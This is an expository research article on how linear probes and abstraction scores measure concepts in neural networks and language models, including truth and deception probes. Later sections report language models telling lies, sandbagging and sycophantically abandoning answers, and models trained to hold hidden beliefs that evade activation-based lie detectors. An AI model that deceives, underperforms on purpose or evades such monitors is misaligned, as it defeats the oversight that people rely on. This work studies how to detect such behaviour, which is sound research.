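Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors the abstraction score, α. Neuroscientists call it parallelism. If g_S and g_SC are perpendicular, then

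α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |g_SC|² / |g_S|²

On the square from the first section, A has a score of 1. In the cube, A's two shifts are at right angles, so its score is 0. If the XOR coordinate were a tenth as long, the score would be 0.98. When the interaction is longer than the main component, the score is negative. The formula doesn't include noise or the other factor's own component, so a factor that accounts for a thousandth of the variance can still have a score of 1.

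A score of 1 is a slightly weaker condition than linear encoding, because it requires the shifts to have the same direction but not the same length. Suppose g_SC points the same way as g_S and is half as long. Changing the shape then shifts the activation by 3g_S for red objects and by g_S for blue ones, so the activation moves in the same direction but three times as far for red objects. Yang and colleagues prove that a score of 1 is equivalent to a common formal definition of linear representation, which also allows the lengths to differ. If g_S and g_SC are perpendicular, the two shifts have the same length, so a score of 1 does imply that the shift is the same vector for both colors.

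Scores between −1 and 1 depend on the coordinates. Shrinking the cube's third coordinate to a tenth of its original size raises A's score from 0 to 0.98, and the next layer could compensate exactly for the change.

Noise in the class means also lowers the score. If activations have 4,096 entries, each with a noise variance of 1, and each class mean comes from 100 examples, the noise in a difference vector has a squared length of about 82. A factor that always adds the same vector of length 9 would then score about 0.5. With 10,000 examples per class, it would score 0.99.

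### Training in one context and testing in another

The abstraction score determines much of a probe's accuracy in a context it was not trained on. Yang and colleagues consider a probe whose weights are the red difference vector scaled to length 1. The average blue square and the average blue circle differ by u_blue, and the part of this difference along the probe's weights is α|u_blue|. If the threshold is halfway between them, each class mean lies α|u_blue|/2 from it. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation σ, the error on blue objects is therefore about

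Φ(−α|u_blue| / 2σ)

For example, suppose g_S and g_SC are at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1, and σ is 1. Then ν is ¼, α is 0.6 and both difference vectors have length 2√5. The error is Φ(−2.24), or 1.3%, on red objects and Φ(−1.34), or 9%, on blue ones. The table covers several lengths of the interaction g_SC and also includes a probe trained on both colours, whose weights point along g_S.

| Length of g_SC | Abstraction score | Red-trained probe, error on red | Red-trained probe, error on blue | Probe trained on both, error on both |
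|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 50% | 2.3% |

A larger interaction moves red squares and red circles further apart, which makes the red-trained probe more accurate on red objects. It also makes that probe less accurate on blue objects. The probe trained on both colours has the same error in every row. Researchers usually train probes on mixed data like this, and the resulting accuracy can't be used to tell how large the interaction is.

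The formula assumes that the researcher adjusts the threshold for blue objects. Without this adjustment, a probe can also fail because blue objects score higher or lower on average than red ones. Suppose, in the example with α = 0.6, that g_C has length 2 and lies at 60 degrees to the probe's weights. Blue objects then score 2 lower than red ones on average, and with the old threshold the probe misclassifies 74% of blue squares and 37% of blue objects overall. Such a shift can cause errors even if α is 1, so poor transfer doesn't prove that there is an interaction.

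### The dispute over XORs and transfer

The last row of the table is the case that worried Marks in the 2024 discussion of XORs in language models. Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on film reviews and tests it on product reviews. Within the film reviews, sentiment and the XOR of sentiment with "is a product review" give the same labels, so the probe relies on both directions. On product reviews, the XOR label flips. If activations vary equally along both directions, their contributions then cancel and the probe performs at chance. Any feature that is constant in the training data could cause the same failure.

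Marks concluded that if models make all such XORs decodable and equally salient, linear probes should fail completely after even a minor change in the data. In practice, probes often transfer fairly well and get gradually worse as the data become less similar to the training data. Marks's own truth probe, trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:", also worked on statements beginning with "Bob:".

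Shah replied that unequal salience is enough to explain this. If the basic feature's component is twice as long as the XOR's, it can outweigh the XOR's contribution even after that contribution changes sign, so the probe still classifies every input correctly, but with less confidence. The numbers above support this. A longer component both receives a larger weight and produces larger values, so lengths of 2 and 1 give contributions in the ratio 4 to 1. When the context changes, the margin shrinks from 4 + 1 to 4 − 1, and only noise causes errors.

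They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah considered it an ordinary case of training data that cannot separate two explanations. One of Shah's examples was an agent that trained in a game where monsters were almost always present and then misbehaved when there were none. Marks thought the agent had learned to value shields because they correlated with high scores in training, and that a researcher could find and remove that correlation. But nobody can balance a dataset against every Boolean function of its features. Marks agreed, however, that this might not matter if the XOR directions are faint enough.

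Many weak interactions can together have a large effect. Suppose shape has a main component of length 2 and interacts with 16 other features, each through a perpendicular component of length 0.5. If all 16 features are constant in the training data and k of them change in the test data, the score between the two datasets is 1 − k/16. A single change lowers the score only to 15/16, but transfer falls to chance when all 16 change. This would produce the gradual decline that researchers observe.

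### The XOR as the concept

We can apply the same test to the XOR. We keep the lengths 2 for g_S and 1 for g_SC, give g_C length 2 as well, and make all three perpendicular. The main component of the XOR is g_SC. Its interaction with colour is g_S, because multiplying sc by c gives s, so ν is 4 and the XOR's score is −0.6. If we take shape as the context instead, the interaction is g_C and the score is again −0.6.

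A probe trained on all four kinds of object can still detect the XOR. With weights along g_SC, its accuracy is 84%, compared with at most 75% without any interaction. But a probe trained to detect the XOR among red objects is wrong about 91% of the time on blue ones. It learns shape, because the XOR labels are the reverse of the shape labels among red objects, but they match the shape labels among blue objects. Halving the noise raises the first probe's accuracy to 98% and the second probe's error rate on blue objects to 99.6%.

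Mixed training data can therefore make shape and the XOR look equally well represented, but their abstraction scores differ. The factor that seems more basic to people doesn't always have the higher score. If g_SC were the longest of the three components, the XOR's score would be positive and the scores for shape and colour would be negative.

### Choosing the contexts

The score reveals an interaction only if the researcher compares contexts that differ in the interacting factor. Suppose the objects also come in two sizes, and size does not interact with shape or colour. If every combination is equally common, the XOR shifts the average activation by the same vector for large and small objects, so its score across sizes is 1, although its score across colours is −0.6. A high score is strong evidence only if the contexts differ in the factors most likely to interact with the concept.

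The experiment by Wójcik and colleagues on monkeys learning an XOR rule shows how the choice of contexts affects the question being tested. The monkeys saw two sets of stimuli, in which one pair of colours (blue and green) had the same roles as another (pink and khaki). Early in learning, neurons that distinguished blue from green tended not to distinguish pink from khaki in the same way, and the correlation between the two selectivities was −0.15. By the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. This shows that the code for the colours' role became consistent across stimulus sets. It doesn't show whether the code was the same for every shape, which would require comparing shapes.

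With more than two factors, researchers also have to choose how to pair the conditions. If a concept divides eight conditions into two groups of four, there are 24 ways to match the two groups one to one, and each gives a different set of difference vectors. Neuroscientists have dealt with this by trying every matching.

### Mixed selectivity and cross-condition generalization

These measures come from work on the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the value of these mixtures in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. A neuron whose response is a weighted sum of shape and colour has linear mixed selectivity and contributes only to g_S and g_C. A neuron that responds to shape differently for each colour has nonlinear mixed selectivity and contributes to g_SC.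 Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout produce many more responses, including the XOR. It is uncertain how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, asked whether a brain area could have the benefits of both arrangements. Two monkeys learned to respond to each of four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Two sets of rules, called contexts, determined the correct action for each image and whether it earned a reward, and they switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After a switch, the monkeys often responded correctly to images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they must have inferred the change from the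 other images.

Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each of these dichotomies, Bernardi and colleagues calculated three measures from the activity of 1,378 neurons.

- Ordinary decoding accuracy comes from a linear decoder trained and tested on different trials of the same eight conditions. Its average over all 35 dichotomies is the shattering dimensionality.
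- Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a decoder trained on some of the conditions and tested on the others, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions.
- The parallelism score compares the difference vectors of matched conditions. They reported the highest value over all the ways of matching, and compared it with the same calculation on shuffled data.

If the eight conditions lie at random points in a space of many neurons, a linear decoder can separate any split of them into two groups, but it won't generalize to conditions it wasn't trained on. If conditions from the same group lie close together, a decoder for that grouping generalizes, but a linear decoder can read out little else. If the conditions form a slightly distorted square, as in the worked example with lengths 2 and 1, a linear decoder can read out the XOR, and decoders for the main factors still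 generalize.

Most of the 35 dichotomies could be decoded from activity in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Before each image appeared, average decoding accuracy was between 70% and 75%, but only a few dichotomies generalized across conditions. The current set of rules and the reward on the previous trial generalized in all three areas. The previous action was decodable in all three areas but generalized only in the prefrontal ones.

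After the image appeared, a decoder could identify the set of rules from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on new conditions. About a second earlier, decoding of the same variable in the same area had generalized to new conditions. High decoding accuracy therefore did not show whether the variable was encoded in a way that generalized.

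Bernardi and colleagues also linked the geometry to behaviour. Generalization for the set of rules was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, whereas ordinary decoding accuracy was not. This difference in significance overstates the contrast, because the two measures fell by similar amounts. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, generalization fell by 0.069 and ordinary accuracy by 0.063, but the estimate for ordinary accuracy was about three times as noisy. The drops were also similar in the anterior cingulate cortex, the other prefrontal area.

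In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers trained an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. In the last hidden layer, linear decoders were accurate for nearly all 35 dichotomies, with an average of 96%. Only the two trained dichotomies generalized significantly better across digits than they would in a random geometry. Since the 33 untrained dichotomies were also decodable, high decoding accuracy could not identify the two that the network had learned.

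### How training changes the score

Yang and colleagues worked out how the abstraction score develops in a network without nonlinearities. The inputs and the training targets each have their own ratio of interaction to main component, ν_x and ν_y. If the four components are perpendicular and the output layer always adjusts at once to the current activations, the score of a network with one hidden layer eventually approaches

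α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

The score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Ordinary classification targets, with one output for shape and another for colour, have no interaction, but targets for predicting the next word may have a considerable one.

Greater depth brings the final score closer to the score of the targets. With L hidden layers, the ratio in the last one is

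ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1))

Suppose the inputs have a score of 0 and the targets a score of 0.6, so that ν_x is 1 and ν_y is ¼. The final score is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.50 with four, and it approaches 0.6 as the number of layers grows. Within a trained network, the score also rises from layer to layer when the last layer's score is higher than the inputs' score.

If the main components dominate in the data and the initial weights are small, the score rises almost to 1 during training and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. A researcher who stops training early could therefore find a nearly perfect score that would have fallen with more training. Larger initial weights lower the peak.

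To see whether these results hold outside the simplified model, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with targets that included some interaction. Larger initial weights again lowered the peak score, and the final score was higher in deeper networks and in later layers. They found a similar trend in recordings from macaques, treating boats, tables, fruits and animals as combinations of two concepts, "natural" and "has limbs". Scores were about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. Decoders trained in one context and tested in the other were 60% to 66% accurate for the inferior temporal cortex and 37% to 39% accurate for V4. The transfer formula predicts accuracy below 50% when the score is negative.

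### The effect of nonlinearities

Yang and colleagues prove that two types of nonlinearity, leaky ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function, either bring the score closer to zero or leave it unchanged. The proof applies to very wide layers and compares each unit's value before and after the nonlinearity. For example, suppose a wide ReLU layer with random weights receives shape and colour at equal strength, with no interaction and no constant term. The score is 1 before the nonlinearity, and their formula gives 0.47 after it.

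An untrained layer can have a clearly positive score for how consistently a concept shifts the activation across contexts if its input already encodes the factors linearly. If there is also little noise, a probe trained in one context would work well in the other. Better-than-chance transfer therefore doesn't show that training produced the encoding. As with probe accuracy, researchers need to compare the score with that of an untrained network.

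The final score before the nonlinearity depends more on the inputs in ReLU networks than in linear ones. In a linear network, interaction-free targets guarantee a score of 1 whatever the inputs. In a ReLU network, under some further symmetry assumptions, they guarantee it only if the interaction component of the inputs is no longer than the main component. As the input interaction grows, the score falls towards −1.

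The proof suggests that removing a nonlinearity should make concepts more consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this in DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a larger relative of the vision network in the previous section, using 4,000 pictures of the cubes and spheres. They replaced the nonlinearity with a linear function in one of the network's 24 blocks at a time and measured the activations immediately after that block. The score for shape rose or stayed the same for every block. The proof doesn't cover this network's nonlinearity, GELU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU.

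They also tested the language model Gemma 4 E2B on 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", and each pair served as its own context. Each concept's score was the average cosine similarity over all 3,160 combinations of two difference vectors. They trained probes on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested them on the other 40.

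| Final layer of Gemma 4 E2B, average over 18 concepts | Original | Last nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The score rose for all 18 concepts, while accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17. For the exception, French to Spanish, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one word out of 80. The average gain in accuracy is also less than one word per concept, so the evidence that removing the nonlinearity improves probes is much weaker than the evidence that it raises the score.

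In the original model, the probe thus reaches 94% accuracy even though the difference vectors are far from parallel. But a score of 0.207 between individual word pairs doesn't rule out a shared vector. If each difference is a fixed vector plus an independent deviation for that pair, the fixed vector makes up about 21% of the squared length. Averaging over 40 pairs would cancel most of the deviations, and two such averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. The deviations might instead depend on the kind of word, so that a change of language shifts nouns and numerals, for example, in different directions. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to group the pairs by kind of word and compare the groups' average shifts.

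## Probes tested on data unlike their training data

Researchers rarely measure difference vectors. More often, they train a probe on one dataset and test it on another that differs systematically from the first. The probe's accuracy on the second dataset is called transfer. Good transfer is better evidence of a linear encoding than accuracy on more data of the same kind, but a probe can transfer poorly for a factor that has a shared encoding and well for one that doesn't.

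### Truth and negation

Truth is the best-studied factor. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested these classifiers and contrast-consistent search, the method behind the XOR debate, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting "not" into the statements lowered the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

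Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler and less ambiguous datasets. One contained statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and another their negations. Others covered Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2 activations at each statement's final full stop and tested them on datasets not used in training. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Probes trained only on plain city statements transferred poorly to negated ones. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated Spanish translations.

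Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and something like "close association", which links Paris with France. The two are correlated in statements without negation, but "Paris is not in France" is false despite the close association. A probe trained on statements without negation would use the directions for both, and the association direction would push its output toward the wrong answer on negated statements.

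Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described this with an equation. Let τ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The activation is then approximately

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the mean of the statement's dataset. In the previous section's terms, the general truth direction t_G is the main component of truth, and the polarity-dependent direction t_P is its interaction with polarity, which reverses under negation.

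They estimated the two vectors by least squares from LLaMA3-8B's activations at layer 12. Their six topics contained 3,167 plain statements and as many negations. They held out each topic in turn and tested the vectors on it. t_G classified both plain and negated statements well, whereas t_P was accurate on plain statements and wrong on nearly all negated ones. A classifier based on this analysis reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies the model produced in more realistic scenarios.

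The relative strength of the two vectors changes across layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The same kind of probe transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, while at layer 12 each explained about 33%. If the vectors are perpendicular and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the abstraction score for truth across polarity rises from about −0.6 at layer 7 to 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues studied a transitional stage in the model's processing.

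### One direction or several

Azizian and colleagues argue that truth has a separate direction for each kind of task. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether its answers were correct. Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5. Training on six datasets did not fix the poor transfer to the seventh, and neither did using a nonlinear probe.

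Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for each kind worked on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that training on a single dataset often fails to find it.

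However, joint training can find a common readout even if the datasets have no encoding vector in common. For example, truth might shift the activation by (1, 0) in one dataset and by (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on either dataset is useless on the other, but the weights (1, 1) work on both. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. A stricter test is to leave one dataset out of the joint training and try the probe on it. The probes of Azizian and colleagues failed this test.

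The two groups also differed in that one probed whether a given statement is true and the other probed whether the model's own answer is right, which may depend more on how difficult the question was. Other results on statements favour a shared direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that poor transfer across negation is due more to the particular language model than to the probe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets, found that this improved transfer, and took the improvement as support for a universal direction.

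Deception probes have produced a similar dispute. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares about 2,000 probes and finds that different datasets need different training prompts, which it presents as evidence against a universal detector. But its clustering analysis suggests that there are fewer underlying directions than prompts.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The table compares these and other transferred probes with probes trained on the test dataset. The last column gives the transferred probe's advantage over chance as a share of the advantage of the probe trained on the test dataset.

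| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if retrained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 | 47% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 | 29% |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 | 0.82 | 22% |
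| Ying and colleagues | One kind of truth | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 | above 0.95 | about 10% |

The factor was decodable in every test dataset, so missing information does not explain the failures.

### Four causes of the same failure

Very different problems can produce the same drop in accuracy. The next table shows four invented cases. In each, the probe is at least 98% accurate on data like its training data. Unless stated otherwise, a factor moves the activation by 2 in either direction from the midpoint, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

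- Shifted mean: all new activations are displaced by 2 along the probe's direction.
- Misleading cue: a second property always accompanied the factor in training and had an equally large effect in a perpendicular direction. In the new data it varies independently.
- Changed noise: the factor moves only the first of two units, by 1.2 either way. The noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8 in the old data and −0.8 in the new.
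- Rotated encoding: the factor's vector has turned by 70 degrees.

| | Accuracy on new data | AUROC on new data | Accuracy after recentring | Accuracy after retraining | Retrained probe on recentred old data | Angle between old and new difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 75% | 0.998 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0° |
| Misleading cue | 75% | 0.86 | 75% | 98% | 98% | 45° |
| Changed noise | 76% | 0.84 | 76% | 98% | 76% | 0° |
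| Rotated encoding | 75% | 0.83 | 75% | 98% | 75% | 70° |

Recentring, which subtracts each dataset's own mean from its activations, repairs only the first case. AUROC also identifies this case, because it depends on how the scores rank the examples, not on the threshold, and a shifted mean doesn't change the ranking. The failures in the previous table are failures of AUROC, so a shifted mean did not cause them.

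Recentring needs no labels, but it assumes that both datasets have the same class balance. If 90% of the new statements are true, subtracting the mean moves the threshold into the true class. In the example, a probe that was 98% accurate without any shift would fall to 69%.

Recalibrating a probe adjusts the slope and threshold of its scores to fit some labelled examples. This can correct a change of scale, but not a bad ranking. A change of scale distorts numerical predictions, as in the transfer between drawing styles, and makes thresholds set to limit false alarms unreliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task to pass as correct. With ordinary thresholds, 34% passed on average, and the probes recognised 52% of the correct answers. The most cautious way of setting the threshold reduced these figures to 9% and 24%.

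Retraining the probe on the new data works in all four cases, so it shows only that the factor is decodable from that data. Testing the retrained probe on the old data is more informative. The probe succeeds there in the case of the misleading cue, because it doesn't use the cue. It fails both when the noise has changed and when the encoding has rotated, but the difference of class means distinguishes these two cases.

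The case of changed noise also shows why dissimilar probes are weak evidence of separate encodings. The best weights are (1, −0.8) for the old data, as in the earlier two-unit example, and (1, 0.8) for the new. Their cosine similarity is only 0.22, although the factor shifts the activation by the same vector in both datasets. A probe that used the difference of means would be less accurate than the optimal probe on the original data, but its accuracy would be 88% on both datasets.

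Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. The weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained for the test dataset is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The weighted measure therefore predicts transfer accurately, but it compares readouts, not encoding vectors.

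### Badly chosen probes

Yoo and Skapars tested whether a better choice of probe would transfer. They kept the 100 leading principal directions of the role-play activations and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play did best on each new dataset. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for insider-trading reports with about 15 directions, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for sandbagging with about 14. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

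However, the search used labels from the new datasets, so its success is less conclusive. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, weights fitted to role-play would have the right sign for sandbagging along about half of the directions, and the search could select those. Testing on held-out examples doesn't remove this advantage.

Yoo and Skapars avoided the problem with a second method. They gave a language model the role-play examples at both extremes of each direction and asked it to judge how well the contrast would generalize. Probes restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions reached 0.88 on insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The insider-trading result is good evidence that the original probe relied on features specific to role-play. The lower sandbagging score may mean that sandbagging has a different encoding or that the selection was still poor.

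Anthropic has suggested that lie detectors may fail because researchers train them on lies the model did not produce, which teaches them the wrong features. To study this, its researchers elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings.

Sometimes the new labels describe a different factor. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because such statements violated the user's expectations. A perfect detector of literal falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

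### Why successful transfer can mislead

The same factor may correlate with the labels in two datasets. Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of their statements correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

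A probe that detects probable text rather than truth would transfer well from statements about cities to statements about Spanish translations. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Probability therefore can't explain why truth probes also work on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

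The change between datasets may also be too small to expose an interaction. A probe that transfers from statements about cities to statements about Spanish translations has not been tested on a new sentence type, nor has a probe for scripted lies been tested on a model with a hidden aim. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reports tests of four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. On prompted lies in 31 models, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

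Lee and colleagues give an older example from word embeddings, in which GloVe vectors solved analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" with 75% accuracy on one test but less than 30% on a larger one. They argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

Even testing a probe in a really different context may not detect that the encoding has rotated, because accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose each class mean lies eight standard deviations from the midpoint, and the difference vectors in the two contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees). By the error formula in the previous section, the transferred probe is still 99% accurate once its threshold is adjusted. Near-perfect transfer therefore shows that the two difference vectors point partly the same way, but they may be far from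 parallel.

### Holding out whole combinations

A better design varies the factor independently of several nuisance factors, properties that might interact with it or stand in for it. For truth, these could be topic, polarity, format and the probability of the text. Each combination of these should contain equal numbers of true and false statements. Researchers then leave all the statements in some combinations out of the training data, and what the result means depends on which combinations they leave out.

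| Training data | Test data | What good transfer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements about cities | Plain Spanish translations | Truth shifts the activation in a similar direction for both topics |
| Plain statements about cities | Negated statements about cities | Truth shifts it in a similar direction for both polarities |
| Plain and negated statements about cities | Plain and negated Spanish translations | A readout that works for both polarities also works for a new topic |
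| Everything except negated Spanish translations | Negated Spanish translations | The readout also works for an unseen combination of familiar properties |

The third and fourth designs suit a practical monitor, but they can't show that truth is linearly encoded across polarity. Training on both polarities cancels the interaction, so the probe can use t_G alone. By training on both, Bürger and colleagues obtained good transfer to new topics at a layer where the shifts for plain and negated statements may be nearly perpendicular. To test whether truth has the same encoding in both kinds of statement, researchers have to train a probe on one polarity and test it on the other.

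Testing transfer in both directions is also useful, because a probe transfers more easily to the dataset where the factor has the larger effect relative to the noise, even if the angle between the two difference vectors is fixed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests both directions with probes for lies that a model tells on instruction and lies that it tells unprompted.

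To interpret each result, researchers need a probe retrained on the new data and a baseline that uses the same training and test combinations on token embeddings or an untrained network. If the transferred probe nearly matches the retrained one, clearly beats the baseline and still works when the most likely nuisance factors change, they can reasonably conclude that the factor has a similar direction across the contexts they tested. They can't conclude that this holds in other contexts, that the shift has the same length everywhere, or that the network uses it. If transfer fails, they can conclude only that this probe doesn't work on the new data. The factor may still be decodable there, and may even have the same encoding vector if the probe relied on the wrong directions.

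### Transfer and inference in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used held-out combinations to test whether a consistent code helps a model reason. In each session a model saw four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", and had to learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each. From time to time all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that only memorised answers would have to relearn each word, but one that inferred the reversal could correct all four after one error. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models. They classified a session as showing inference if the model was right significantly more often than chance on the first new word after an error.

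They then trained linear decoders to predict from the activations which of the two sets of answers, or contexts, applied. In the strictest test, they trained the decoder on two of the words and tested it on the other two.

| Decoding the context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy on held-out words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
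| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three measures were higher when the model made the inference. Zeng and Wang emphasize the more consistent geometry, but ordinary decoding accuracy for the context also rose, which could explain much of the improvement on held-out words. In a related analysis of the higher layers, ordinary accuracy rose by 0.180 and generalization to held-out conditions by 0.155, so the improvement there was not specific to generalization.

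Two training experiments tested the link further. Fine-tuning the models to predict responses and outcomes in other sessions of the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. It also raised the parallelism score for context from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training objective included no geometric term.

In the second experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the model only on the geometry of its activations, not on predicting text. They grouped the activations by context, correct response and outcome, and penalised the model when the difference vectors for any of these variables were not parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after an error rose from 45% to 63%. The gain was about 21 percentage points when the penalty applied only to the higher layers, and about 5 points, which was not statistically significant,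 when it applied only to the lower layers.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations' geometry changed the model's behaviour. But the penalty used the true context and correct response for every trial, so training also gave the model information about the task. A control that used the same labels to make the conditions separable, without making their difference vectors parallel, would show how much of the gain came from the geometry.

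## Interventions on the probed direction

A probe that passes every transfer test shows only that its readout works on many kinds of input. To learn whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use, because a researcher fits the probe's weights to the factor, while the later layers' weights are fixed. Suppose that the later layers receive only Wh, for some matrix W. If a factor's encoding vector v satisfies Wv = 0, the factor's contribution to h affects nothing downstream, even if the layer encodes the factor linearly and a probe reads it perfectly. Networks often have many such directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 3,072 nonlinear units in each block.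 The rest of the network receives only 768 weighted sums of these units, so their activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without any effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a factor epiphenomenal if it can be read but doesn't influence the output.

Researchers use three kinds of intervention to test for use.

| Test | Change to the activation | Measurement | Control | Meaning of a positive result |
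|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete the component along the direction | Loss of performance | Delete equally many random directions | The output depends on something along the deleted directions |
| Steering | Add a multiple of a vector | Shift in behaviour | Add random vectors of equal length, and check unrelated behaviours | Later layers respond to the vector as expected |
| Swapping | Replace the component with its value from another input | Whether the output fits the new value | Swap along random directions, and between inputs with the same value | Changing this component is enough to change the factor's effect |

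### Encoded without being needed

Early evidence that a probe can decode a property the network does not use came from changing the training data. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of all pairs, then probed both for the tense of new sentences.

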